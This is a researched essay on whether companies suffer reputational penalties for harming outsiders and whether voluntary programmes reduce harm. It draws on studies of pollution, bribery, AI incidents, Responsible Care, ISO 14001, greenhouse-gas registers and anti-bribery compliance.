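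Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the earlier analysis and again found no statistically significant reputational penalty. The same was true of more recent violations, after which share prices fell less. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the firms. If legal penalties account for nearly all of what violators lose, this relative decline is discouraging. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the replication was not fully independent.

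*Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) examines all 143 US enforcement actions from 1978 to May 2013 against listed companies for bribing foreign officials. Thirteen of the firms were also charged with financial fraud. Those 13 lost 33.1% of their share value on average, including a reputational loss of 18.8%. The other 130 lost 2.6% on average, and their reputational loss was negligible. Investors seem to have cared far more about being lied to than about the bribery itself.

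That comparison rests on only thirteen firms, which had also paid larger bribes than the others. The fraud charges were not directly about the bribes, but both were reported in the same announcements, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The result for the larger group is more secure. On average, the projects those firms had won through bribery left them better off by 0.4% of the firm's value, even after all the costs of getting caught. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that a bribing firm had a 6.4% chance of facing enforcement. At that rate, total penalties would have had to be about eight times as large to cancel the expected profit from the average bribe.

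### When do investors react to harm to outsiders?

*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents at 2,309 listed American firms from 2007 to 2020. Share prices fell by an average of 0.08% to 0.12% after these reports. They fell after social incidents in general, but after environmental incidents only when the damage was severe. The falls were larger when influential media carried the story, and in industries that already attract public scrutiny, such as energy and chemicals.

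So investors give some weight to harm to outsiders. But these falls are small, about $10 million for a firm worth $10 billion, and they include whatever investors expected the firm to pay in fines and damages. "Social" incidents also include harm to the firm's own staff, such as bad working conditions. The study is therefore good evidence that severity and publicity matter, but weaker evidence that harming outsiders damages a firm's reputation.

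Severity may matter most for a catastrophe. In 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and immediately killed more than 3,000 people. Muktadir-Al-Mukit cites an estimate that the disaster cut the company's share price by 31.5%, even though most of the victims did not do business with Union Carbide. Investors could also foresee enormous compensation claims, so the whole fall can't be attributed to reputation. Still, the average effect of ordinary permit violations and spills is a poor guide to the effect of a disaster on that scale.

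Earlier research on bad environmental and social news is also mixed. Several of the studies that Muktadir-Al-Mukit reviews found that prices fell, while one found that prices responded to good news about financially important matters but not to bad news. Another reason for some caution is that the clearest results come from a small group of researchers, with Karpoff having worked on the original studies of pollution, false accounts and bribery. The British results, which come from different researchers and a different legal system, support the same pattern and make it much more believable.

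Share prices also have limits that a larger sample won't fix. They reflect what investors expect the firm to lose, not what its victims lost, so a firm could escape a reputational penalty because it did little damage or because it did severe damage to people who could not impose losses on it. Event studies cover only firms that were caught. They can also miss a bad reputation that investors already knew about, because the share price was already low before the latest scandal.

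The last step of the calculation also introduces error, because it counts whatever the researcher can't explain as part of the reputational penalty, including investors' wrong guesses about future lawsuits. Comparing a company with its rivals can make this worse. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of the chip makers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel pushes AMD's shares up, an industry index that includes AMD rises as well, and Intel's fall looks larger against that index. This could be a serious problem in studies of AI companies, because news about one developer often changes what investors think of the others.

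### What do investors make of AI risks?

OpenAI and Anthropic have had no public share price for most of the time they have sold AI models. A private company's value usually becomes public only when it raises money, so researchers can't measure how it changes in the three days around an incident. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, but the financial effect of a chatbot's mistake is tiny compared with Alphabet's revenue. Most of the evidence from share prices therefore concerns companies that use AI rather than develop it.

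*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the most dramatic figure, an average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at American financial firms. The sample included only five firms, and one firm in deep trouble could account for most of that average, so it would be unwise to expect a similar loss at an AI developer.

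*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines whether investors worry about AI accidents before they happen. It compares how shares in non-technology firms performed in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, grouping the firms by ratings of how well they managed environmental, social and governance risks. Shares in the worst-rated fifth fell by 2.9% relative to expectations, while those in the best-rated fifth rose by about 1%. The gap was larger among firms more exposed to AI and depended mainly on the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security.

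Other evidence supports their reading. The price of insurance against a steep fall rose more for firms with poor social ratings than for better-rated firms, while analysts' profit forecasts did not change differently for the two groups. Poorly rated firms also did worse around 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, amid reports of disagreement over safety.

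But this reflects expected trouble, mostly with customers' data, and it did not leave shareholders in the badly rated firms worse off for long. Among firms with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as investors' reward for bearing the risk. A manager might reasonably conclude that neglecting the risk had cost little.

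Company filings are another indirect measure of which harms companies expect to lose money over, because American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved and checked whether each company disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

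In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the changes.

The gap also widens as more people share the harm. Filings missed 41% of incidents that hurt individuals or organisations, 53% of those that hurt groups and 78% of those that hurt society. When companies did disclose the risk behind an AI system's failure, they usually named only themselves as the victim.

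These figures fit the counterparty pattern, but Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. A company might leave out a harm that does cost it money, or include a general warning because its lawyers are thorough. Which harms companies mention can also change. Before 2024, the filings missed 85% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that demeaned a group of people, but since then they have missed 3%. Over the same periods, the share of harms to society that they missed fell only from 99% to 96%.

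The National Law Review reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies cite reputational harm as an AI risk, more than cite any other. That figure measures what managers fear, or at least what they think they should tell investors, and the companies' actual losses could be much smaller.

### Do users leave over safety?

Users of AI models can react faster than investors in private companies, and in early 2026 many did. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. That night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. From Friday to Saturday, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads rose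 by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

The shift was smaller than those percentages suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday, but the weekend probably explains some of that drop, since use was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Its worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's and grew by 3% on Monday. Lee's figures stop on 3 March, too early to show whether people who had left stayed away. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear.

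The users' motives are also unclear. According to Computing's *Claude tops App Store as Pentagon deal reshapes AI rivalry*, Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Few users could have compared how the two companies' limits would work in practice. Some may have been punishing OpenAI for dealing with the Pentagon at all, or the Trump administration for its treatment of Anthropic. Others may have tried Claude because it was in the news. Even so, the episode is mild evidence against the idea that customers react only when a company might hurt them. American users might have worried about being surveilled themselves, but most people an autonomous weapon could kill are strangers to them. Switching chatbots is also much easier than switching banks, so users can act on a fairly weak moral preference.

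App data can't show whether engineers chose a different employer or investors moved their money over the dispute. It also leaves out large customers with long contracts, who may weigh safety differently from someone with a free account. Counterparties can punish a company for having safeguards as well as for lacking them. In this case, one very large customer, the Pentagon, wanted fewer restrictions, and work worth up to $200 million passed from Anthropic to OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

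## Did voluntary environmental programmes cut pollution and accidents?

In the 1980s one company's disaster damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry. Gas leaked from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal in 1984, and another leak followed at the company's pesticide plant in West Virginia. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40% to 58%. Polls also showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. A careful company therefore couldn't repair its reputation alone, and had reason to worry about how its rivals ran their plants.

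The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the decade with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme was meant to improve members' environmental and safety performance, and thereby public opinion of the industry. American law requires plants to report their toxic releases and serious accidents, so researchers could check the results without relying on the association's claims. This makes the programme a good test of whether companies that act partly for their reputation also reduce harm.

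### What did members promise?

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, plant and worker safety, and how suppliers and customers handled chemicals. They specified which procedures companies should have but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet that requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

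Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can punish each other. The association relied instead on embarrassment, at meetings where leading companies could put pressure on those that had fallen behind.

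In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about the environmental and safety policies that members had promised to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other member companies in 1996. When the group repeated its test two years later, only 25% of plants were willing and able to provide the information. This is policy-practice decoupling, at least for the promise of openness. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a plant that doesn't answer questions from the public may still maintain its equipment well.

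### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency response under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's reported emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size in its branch of the industry would normally emit.

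The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large and well known, and their plants were dirtier than others of the same size and type. After 1990 they also reduced their emissions more slowly, relative to similar plants, than companies outside the programme. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after the programme began, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards non-members. They also describe how membership could make careful and careless companies look alike.

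The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between plants. Their evidence that membership didn't help is therefore stronger than their evidence that it did harm. But that more cautious test relied only on plants whose membership changed, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that there were few such plants. They also found the output data unreliable, since a plant whose production fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Companies may also have joined because they were struggling to clean up, in which case their slow progress is weak evidence about the programme's effect.

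To deal with this, researchers look for an instrument, a factor that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome they are measuring. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of a company's other plants. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana, but people in New Jersey have no direct influence on what the Louisiana plant emits. A second set of instruments, which could also be used for companies with a single plant, included whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

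*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

The first set of instruments would give misleading estimates if cleaner methods spread easily within a company, because Dow's engineers could then use in Louisiana what they had learned in New Jersey. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for this kind of problem, but such tests can't rule it out. The exact size of the increase is therefore less certain than the finding that there was no reduction, which both teams reached using different methods.

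### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had a higher accident rate, at 1.59 a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. They still concluded that the programme prevented accidents, because the plants that joined seemed to be more dangerous to begin with.

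Their model estimates two equations together:

- A company joins if α₁ × instrument + α₂ × plant and company characteristics is greater than ε.
- A plant has an accident if β₁ × membership + β₂ × plant and company characteristics is greater than ν.

The characteristics include the plant's size, its pollution and its past safety inspections. The terms ε and ν represent everything the researchers could not observe. If the companies most inclined to join also own unusually dangerous plants, ε and ν are correlated, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute existing dangers to the programme. The researchers estimated this correlation at 0.29 and adjusted for it, so β₁ represents the effect of membership.

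The instrument was the share of a company's reported toxic releases that were "hazardous air pollutants", which the law already required it to control. A company with a high share could join and meet much of the pollution promise at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that these controls would not affect accidents directly, because equipment that burns or absorbs fumes before they leave a plant doesn't stop pressure building up in a tank or a worker falling. Separate government agencies enforce the pollution and accident rules.

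The table gives yearly accident rates per 100 plants. The last two columns are the model's estimates for member plants.

| Type of accident | Actual rate, non-members | Actual rate, members | Estimated rate if members had not joined | Estimated rate as members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Leaks, fires, explosions and breaches of rules related to the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
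| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

For all accidents, this is a 69% reduction. It is significant only at the 10% level, which means that if membership had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The reduction in fatal accidents was not significant even at the 10% level.

The estimates also conflict with one another. The model implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds a year per 100 plants, but 6.70 of the kind in the second row. This is impossible, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first. The programme may still have prevented accidents, but these figures don't reliably show how many. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants,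 less than a quarter of the main estimate.

There is also some doubt about the instrument, a company's share of hazardous air pollutants. In an appendix to the later study *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) found that companies with a higher share were less likely to join, whereas those in the earlier sample were more likely to. The two analyses cover different years and control for different factors, so the later one doesn't refute the earlier one. But Li and colleagues had a plausible reason to expect a higher share to discourage joining, since a company that already faces expensive legal requirements may not want more obligations. If a higher share can make companies either more or less likely to join, the account of why they joined is harder to trust.

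Li and colleagues (2014) applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They thought the benefit might have been limited to the early years, or that other plants might have caught up. The original estimate may also have been too high.

### Why might accidents fall when pollution does not?

If the accident result is at least partly right, the programme reduced accidents but not toxic releases. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain this difference by what companies stood to gain. Preventing accidents saves money because accidents lead to compensation claims and higher insurance costs. Many of the toxic releases were unregulated, and cutting them did not necessarily bring any profit.

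The costs also differed, because companies often need new equipment to reduce pollution but can prevent some accidents by getting senior managers to pay attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Plants also had to audit their own safety, and workers had an interest in making the improvements work.

Given the difference in visibility, we would expect much the same pattern. An explosion makes the news, and people know whose plant it was. A chemical that drifts over a town may cause illness decades later, and doctors may never trace the illness to a particular company. In terms of the coverage ratio, people are much more likely to notice the explosion and connect it to the firm. Its victims are also often the firm's own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms third parties.

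But plants reported the emissions in these studies to a public register, which is where the researchers got their figures. Members still did no better than other companies, even though anyone could check. One reason may be that poor performance is hard to see in the raw figures. A reader would have to allow for the toxicity of each chemical and the size of each plant to tell a badly run plant from a large one.

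Researchers could separate the two explanations more easily by comparing harms that are conspicuous but cheap for the company with harms that are hidden but expensive. If members reduced black smoke that cost them nothing in fines or claims but neglected invisible leaks that wasted valuable chemicals, visibility would be the better explanation. The accident and pollution studies don't allow that comparison, because serious accidents are both conspicuous and expensive. Visibility probably contributed to the difference, but liability and the cost of prevention could account for most of it.

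King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the researcher Joseph Rees credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, they faced less competition, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies faced no comparable threat for breaking Responsible Care's codes.

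### What did compulsory audits change?

By 2002 companies had begun to distance themselves from Responsible Care. Laws and regulations by then covered 75% of the activities it had originally required, up from 13% in 1988. The association redesigned the programme and made outside certification, which critics had long asked for, compulsory from 2005. Independent auditors had to visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and every member had to complete the first round by the end of 2007.

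Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change at member plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same period, so that a decline common to both groups would not be attributed to the audits. They found no statistically detectable effect on average, and several alternative models gave the same result. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

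These results may reflect what the auditors checked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in an earlier draft that certification required companies to have processes for setting environmental goals, assessing progress and meeting those goals, but did not limit emissions. A company with high emissions could therefore pass if its procedures were in order. This looks like means-ends decoupling, because the audits gave outsiders better evidence that companies had carried out the programme, while emissions continued much as they would have anyway.

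Certification may also have made little difference because by then the law already required most of what the auditors looked for, or because companies had enough reasons of their own to prevent accidents. Normal variation in emissions could hide a small improvement, so the findings are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against any benefit. Adding an outside auditor was clearly not enough to produce a large reduction here.

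The association was not very open about its membership either, although its programme was intended to increase public trust. Li and colleagues reported that it refused to give them membership records despite repeated phone calls and emails. They had data for 2001 and 2005 but not for the years between, so they had to assume that companies on both lists had remained members throughout. This assumption probably had little effect on their results.

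### Does the ISO 14001 certificate work better?

Members of Responsible Care could satisfy the new requirement with a certificate that also covered ISO 14001, the International Organization for Standardization's environmental management standard, which companies use worldwide. To get the certificate, a plant must set environmental objectives, train its staff, assign responsibilities and audit itself, and an outside auditor must confirm that it has done so. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 sets no limits on pollution, but studies of it have produced more encouraging results.

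Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution and found that those with the certificate reduced their emissions more than those without it. In another article, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities and found that those with the certificate obeyed air pollution law better than they would have without it. Toffel (2006), in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, found that the standard attracted plants that were already cleaner, which then improved further. But the size and significance of his results varied considerably with the comparison group and the measure of performance.

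King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, distinguished between running an environmental management system and getting it certified, which other researchers had usually combined. A plant can run a system without certifying it. Among 7,899 American plants, those with a working system improved their environmental performance the following year, but certification had no significant additional effect.

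The researchers inferred that a plant had a working management system if it reported production changes that came from, for example, an internal audit or a formal employee suggestion scheme. Systems that existed only on paper would usually not have counted. The result therefore supports management systems that lead people to change how a plant operates, but provides little evidence about manuals that nobody uses.

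This partly reconciles the studies. Potoski and Prakash may have found an effect of the management systems that usually come with a certificate, and King and colleagues saw no conflict between those results and their own. King and colleagues could also easily have missed a gradual benefit, because most of the certified plants had held their certificates only briefly. They disagree with Toffel about which plants seek certificates, having found that these plants were dirtier than others in their industry. A buyer who took the certificate as proof of a clean plant would therefore have been wrong.

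Plants were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification when their customers were far away or abroad, or had a continuing relationship with the plant and wanted to monitor its conduct. Many of these plants had introduced their management systems before ISO 14001 existed, and later used the certificate to get credit for the work. King and colleagues call this "reverse decoupling", because the real change came before the public symbol. An outsider who knew only that a plant wanted to impress its customers might have wrongly concluded that there was no real management system behind the certificate.

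Their results also show why a useful management standard may be a poor costly signal. The worst plants have the most to gain from adopting it because they have the most to improve, and as more of them adopt it, the certificate becomes less useful for identifying the best plants.

ISO 14001 appears to have reduced pollution, but a very similar audit under Responsible Care did not, which is harder to explain. One likely reason is that plants chose ISO 14001 themselves, and their managers often already intended to make changes. Researchers try to correct for this, but they can't observe every intention. Responsible Care imposed certification on all its members, including those that only wanted to stay in the association. The studies also cover different periods, since the main ISO 14001 studies appeared before Responsible Care's audits had properly begun. If willing managers account for much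 of the benefit, making the same certificate compulsory will achieve less than the early studies suggest.

### Can a company get credit for improvements it has not made?

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary register for companies to report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Its generous rules let them report on a single project or the whole company, and measure cuts against a year between 1987 and 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical baseline. In an invented example, an electricity company opens a coal plant that adds two million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and fits more efficient equipment elsewhere that saves 100,000 tonnes. It could report the 100,000 tonnes and leave out the coal plant.

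Electricity companies also had to give a federal regulator detailed figures on the fuel they burned, from which researchers could work out their actual emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared these emissions with what companies had reported to the register. Companies that took part in the register increased their emissions overall while reporting reductions, whereas those that stayed out reduced theirs. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, an account of an earlier version of the research, says that actual emissions had risen in 323 of the 550 reports.

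The companies that joined the register were mostly large and under strong pressure from regulators. Pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to join, perhaps because those groups saw the register as greenwashing. Joining had no significant effect on carbon intensity, the amount of carbon a company emitted relative to its output, so the register did not obviously make companies dirtier. But it let them disclose selectively on a large scale, claiming progress while their total emissions rose.

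Investment funds can also benefit from making a pledge, and their reward is easier to measure. Fund managers who sign the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment commit to considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose investments and use their influence as shareholders. Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, found that mutual funds attracted much more money after their managers signed. ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020) reports a figure from an earlier draft of the paper, an inflow of 4.3% a quarter for six quarters, compared with the six months before signing. At that rate, a $1 billion fund would gain nearly $290 million in a year and a half, even if the value of its investments did not change.

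On average, the funds' ESG scores did not improve. Kim and Yoon found no evidence that managers bought shares in companies with high scores or sold those with low ones. Investors who sign the principles are also meant to press companies to improve, which might mean keeping shares in a badly rated company, but the companies in these funds did not improve their ESG performance either. Ratings are a crude measure of what companies do, and an average can hide some managers who took the pledge seriously. Still, on this evidence, investors who moved their money after a fund signed had little reason to expect it to be invested differently.

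## Did anti-bribery programmes reduce bribery?

American chemical plants had to report the pollution they released, so researchers could compare it with the companies' promises. Nobody reports bribes this way, because both the person paying and the official want to hide them. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as press allegations, sales in corrupt countries and the time a firm spends investigating another company before buying it.

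A typical anti-bribery programme starts with a written ban on bribes and rules on gifts, political donations and sponsorship. The company trains its staff, gives them a hotline for reporting suspicions, audits its books and puts a senior manager in charge. It also checks its agents, because a firm that wants a government contract abroad often hires a local agent, who may bribe officials out of the commission without anyone at headquarters asking how the agent won the contract.

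The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that oversees a treaty against bribing foreign officials, surveyed 130 business people in 28 countries for *Corporate Anti-Corruption Compliance Drivers, Mechanisms, and Ideas for Change* (2020). Of the 124 whose companies had an anti-bribery programme, 88.7% said that protecting the company's reputation was a significant or very significant reason for setting it up, and 80.7% said the same about avoiding prosecution or other legal action. Of the 60 people who also named the strongest motive, 58.3% included reputation in their answer and 31.7% included prosecution.

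The respondents volunteered, and more than three-quarters worked in legal or compliance departments, so these percentages may not hold for companies in general. The two fears also overlap, because the public often learns about a bribe through a prosecution. Managers may worry about their company's reputation more than they need to, since American firms caught bribing without also committing fraud suffered a negligible reputational penalty in the share-price studies. But investors aren't the only people whose reaction matters, and one respondent feared that a prosecution could bar the company from selling in important markets such as the United States.

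### Does the law reward appearances?

Krawiec (2003) argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that American law encouraged companies to adopt programmes that looked good but did little. Under federal sentencing guidelines from 1991, a court multiplies a base fine by between 0.05 and 4, depending on how blameworthy the company is. An effective compliance programme can reduce the fine by up to 60%.

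A court can easily confirm that a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, but after a crime it is much harder to tell whether these measures usually prevent crimes. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the outward features of a good programme and carry on. Krawiec thought that honest companies lose too. Some employee in a large organisation will eventually break the law, so even a company whose managers already discourage misconduct has to buy the same structures to protect itself against a heavy fine.

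She traced the model to a scandal over fraud and kickbacks among American defence contractors in the 1980s. Fifty-five contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes, training and hotlines, and largely fended off federal regulators. Their representatives then testified to the commission writing the sentencing guidelines, and the final guidelines closely resembled the contractors' agreement. Some people in the compliance industry joked that the 1991 guidelines would keep ethics consultants employed.

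Between 1994 and 2001, courts reduced the sentences of only two organisations for having an effective compliance programme. Krawiec argued that companies had still responded to the incentive, citing a survey in which 53% of ethics officers said the sentencing guidelines had greatly influenced their organisation's commitment to ethics. The survey supports her claim that the guidelines spread compliance programmes, but it doesn't show that cosmetic programmes reliably led to lower sentences.

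Prosecutors probably matter more than courts here. The OECD found that 78% of foreign bribery cases resolved between 1999 and mid-2018 ended without a trial, and that many countries consider a company's compliance programme when they settle a case. Prosecutors can also recognise an empty programme, at least when the company has done almost nothing. In a settlement with the American company Titan, the Justice Department noted that Titan's only policy on foreign bribery was a statement in its code of ethics, which every employee had to sign each year. Titan neither enforced the policy nor told its staff anything about the law.

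Krawiec wrote about corporate misconduct in general, with particular attention to employment discrimination, which researchers had studied more. Her explanation of why companies might fake compliance applies well to bribery, but it can't show how many anti-bribery programmes are fake.

### What did British companies disclose?

The UK Bribery Act, which came into force in July 2011, made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery on its behalf. A company can defend itself by proving that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent it. In *Corporate Disclosures on Curbing Bribery and the UK Bribery Act 2010*, Islam, Haque and colleagues checked the reports of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange for 38 kinds of anti-bribery information. Between 2009 and 2012, the total number of disclosures rose from 1,076 to 2,020 in annual reports and from 756 to 1,909 in separate social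 responsibility reports.

Companies mostly described their procedures. In 2012, 82 of the 91 companies with social responsibility reports mentioned a code or policy against bribery in them. Only two of those reports gave the amount spent on anti-bribery training, and four gave the number of employees dismissed for bribery-related reasons.

Islam and colleagues then searched the news from July 2011 to December 2012 and found allegations that 17 of the companies had bribed foreign officials. Seven disclosed nothing about at least one allegation and gave no substantial account of any other, eight gave only general information, and two gave a full account. The pattern was much the same before the Act.

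This is good evidence of selective disclosure, but weaker evidence that the programmes failed. Some of the allegations never led to a conviction, and a company fighting a case has legal reasons to say little. A company whose programme stops most bribes could still refuse to discuss a bribe it missed. The Act also gave companies a reason to advertise their procedures, whether or not those procedures worked.

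*Corporate Reporting on Corruption* (2015) raises a similar doubt about voluntary disclosure. In the 933 sustainability reports it analysed, companies at greater risk of corruption reported less about it. Companies' answers to surveys about bribery can also be unreliable. Cheng and Jandhyala compared survey answers from up to 9,262 firms in 20 countries shortly before and after American enforcement actions. Firms that the authorities had not targeted gave more socially acceptable answers about bribery afterwards, even when American law did not apply to them. A survey could therefore show bribery falling when firms had only become more careful about what they admitted.

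### Do firms with stronger programmes face fewer allegations?

The best evidence that disclosed programmes reflect real efforts comes from ratings by Transparency International, a campaigning organisation. In 2007 it scored large companies out of 50 on the anti-corruption efforts described in their public documents. Half the points were for management systems, such as training, whistleblower protection and checks on business partners, which it considered more credible than policy statements. Over a quarter of the companies disclosed almost nothing.

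Healy and Serafeim (2012), in *Causes and Consequences of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*, used the scores of 480 of these companies. Simply comparing scores with allegations would be misleading, because an oil company that deals with corrupt governments may have both a detailed policy and many allegations against it. So they predicted each company's score from factors such as industry, home country and exposure to prosecution, and measured how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. They then counted articles in major publications that linked the company to corruption over the next three years, adjusting for earlier allegations and overall press coverage.

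Companies that scored higher than predicted had fewer such articles. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with 15% fewer articles in 2008, 18% fewer in 2009 and 46% fewer in 2010, though the last figure is less reliable. The study later appeared in an accounting journal, and the American Accounting Association's *Yielding to corruption abroad boosts companies' local sales but not its profits* gives the difference as 15% to 20%.

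Press allegations are a crude measure of bribery because journalists may look less closely at companies with a good image. The programme would then protect the company's reputation without changing its conduct. Healy and Serafeim's sales figures are more persuasive, because a company would not lose sales through a programme that existed only for show.

| Average sales growth, 2007–2010 | Higher score than predicted | Lower score than predicted |
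|---|---|---|
| More corrupt markets | 2.6% | 14.1% |
| Less corrupt markets | 0.1% | −4.3% |

The difference in the less corrupt markets was not statistically significant, so the high scorers seem to have lost sales specifically where bribes help to win them, rather than growing slowly everywhere. Healy and Serafeim found a similar pattern among 72 companies that dealt mainly in commodities such as oil and metals. Products differ little in those industries, so it is less likely that the high scorers lost sales because they sold different products in the more corrupt countries.

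The faster growth of the low scorers did not make them more valuable. As their sales in corrupt markets rose, their return on shareholders' money fell, perhaps partly because bribes are expensive. American authorities alleged that bribes averaged 3.2% of sales in a sample of corrupt transactions at Siemens, a German engineering company that settled a major bribery case in 2008. Healy and Serafeim estimated that the effects of faster growth and lower returns on company value almost exactly cancelled out. Investors therefore had little financial reason to prefer either kind of company, but a manager paid on local sales would have had a strong reason to tolerate bribery.

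The study can't show that the programmes caused these differences, because it used only one year of scores, and managers who dislike corruption might both write a better policy and turn down suspicious contracts. Still, companies that disclosed strong programmes behaved differently on average, which is hard to explain if most of those programmes were cosmetic.

### What happened when US enforcement reached foreign firms?

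The United States banned the bribery of foreign officials in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The Act also requires companies to keep accurate records and maintain internal controls, so prosecutors can bring a civil case over bad bookkeeping without proving that anyone intended to bribe. For nearly three decades, prosecutors rarely used the Act and almost never pursued foreign companies. They brought 53 successful prosecutions up to 2004 and over 300 in the following 15 years, more than a third of them against foreign firms.

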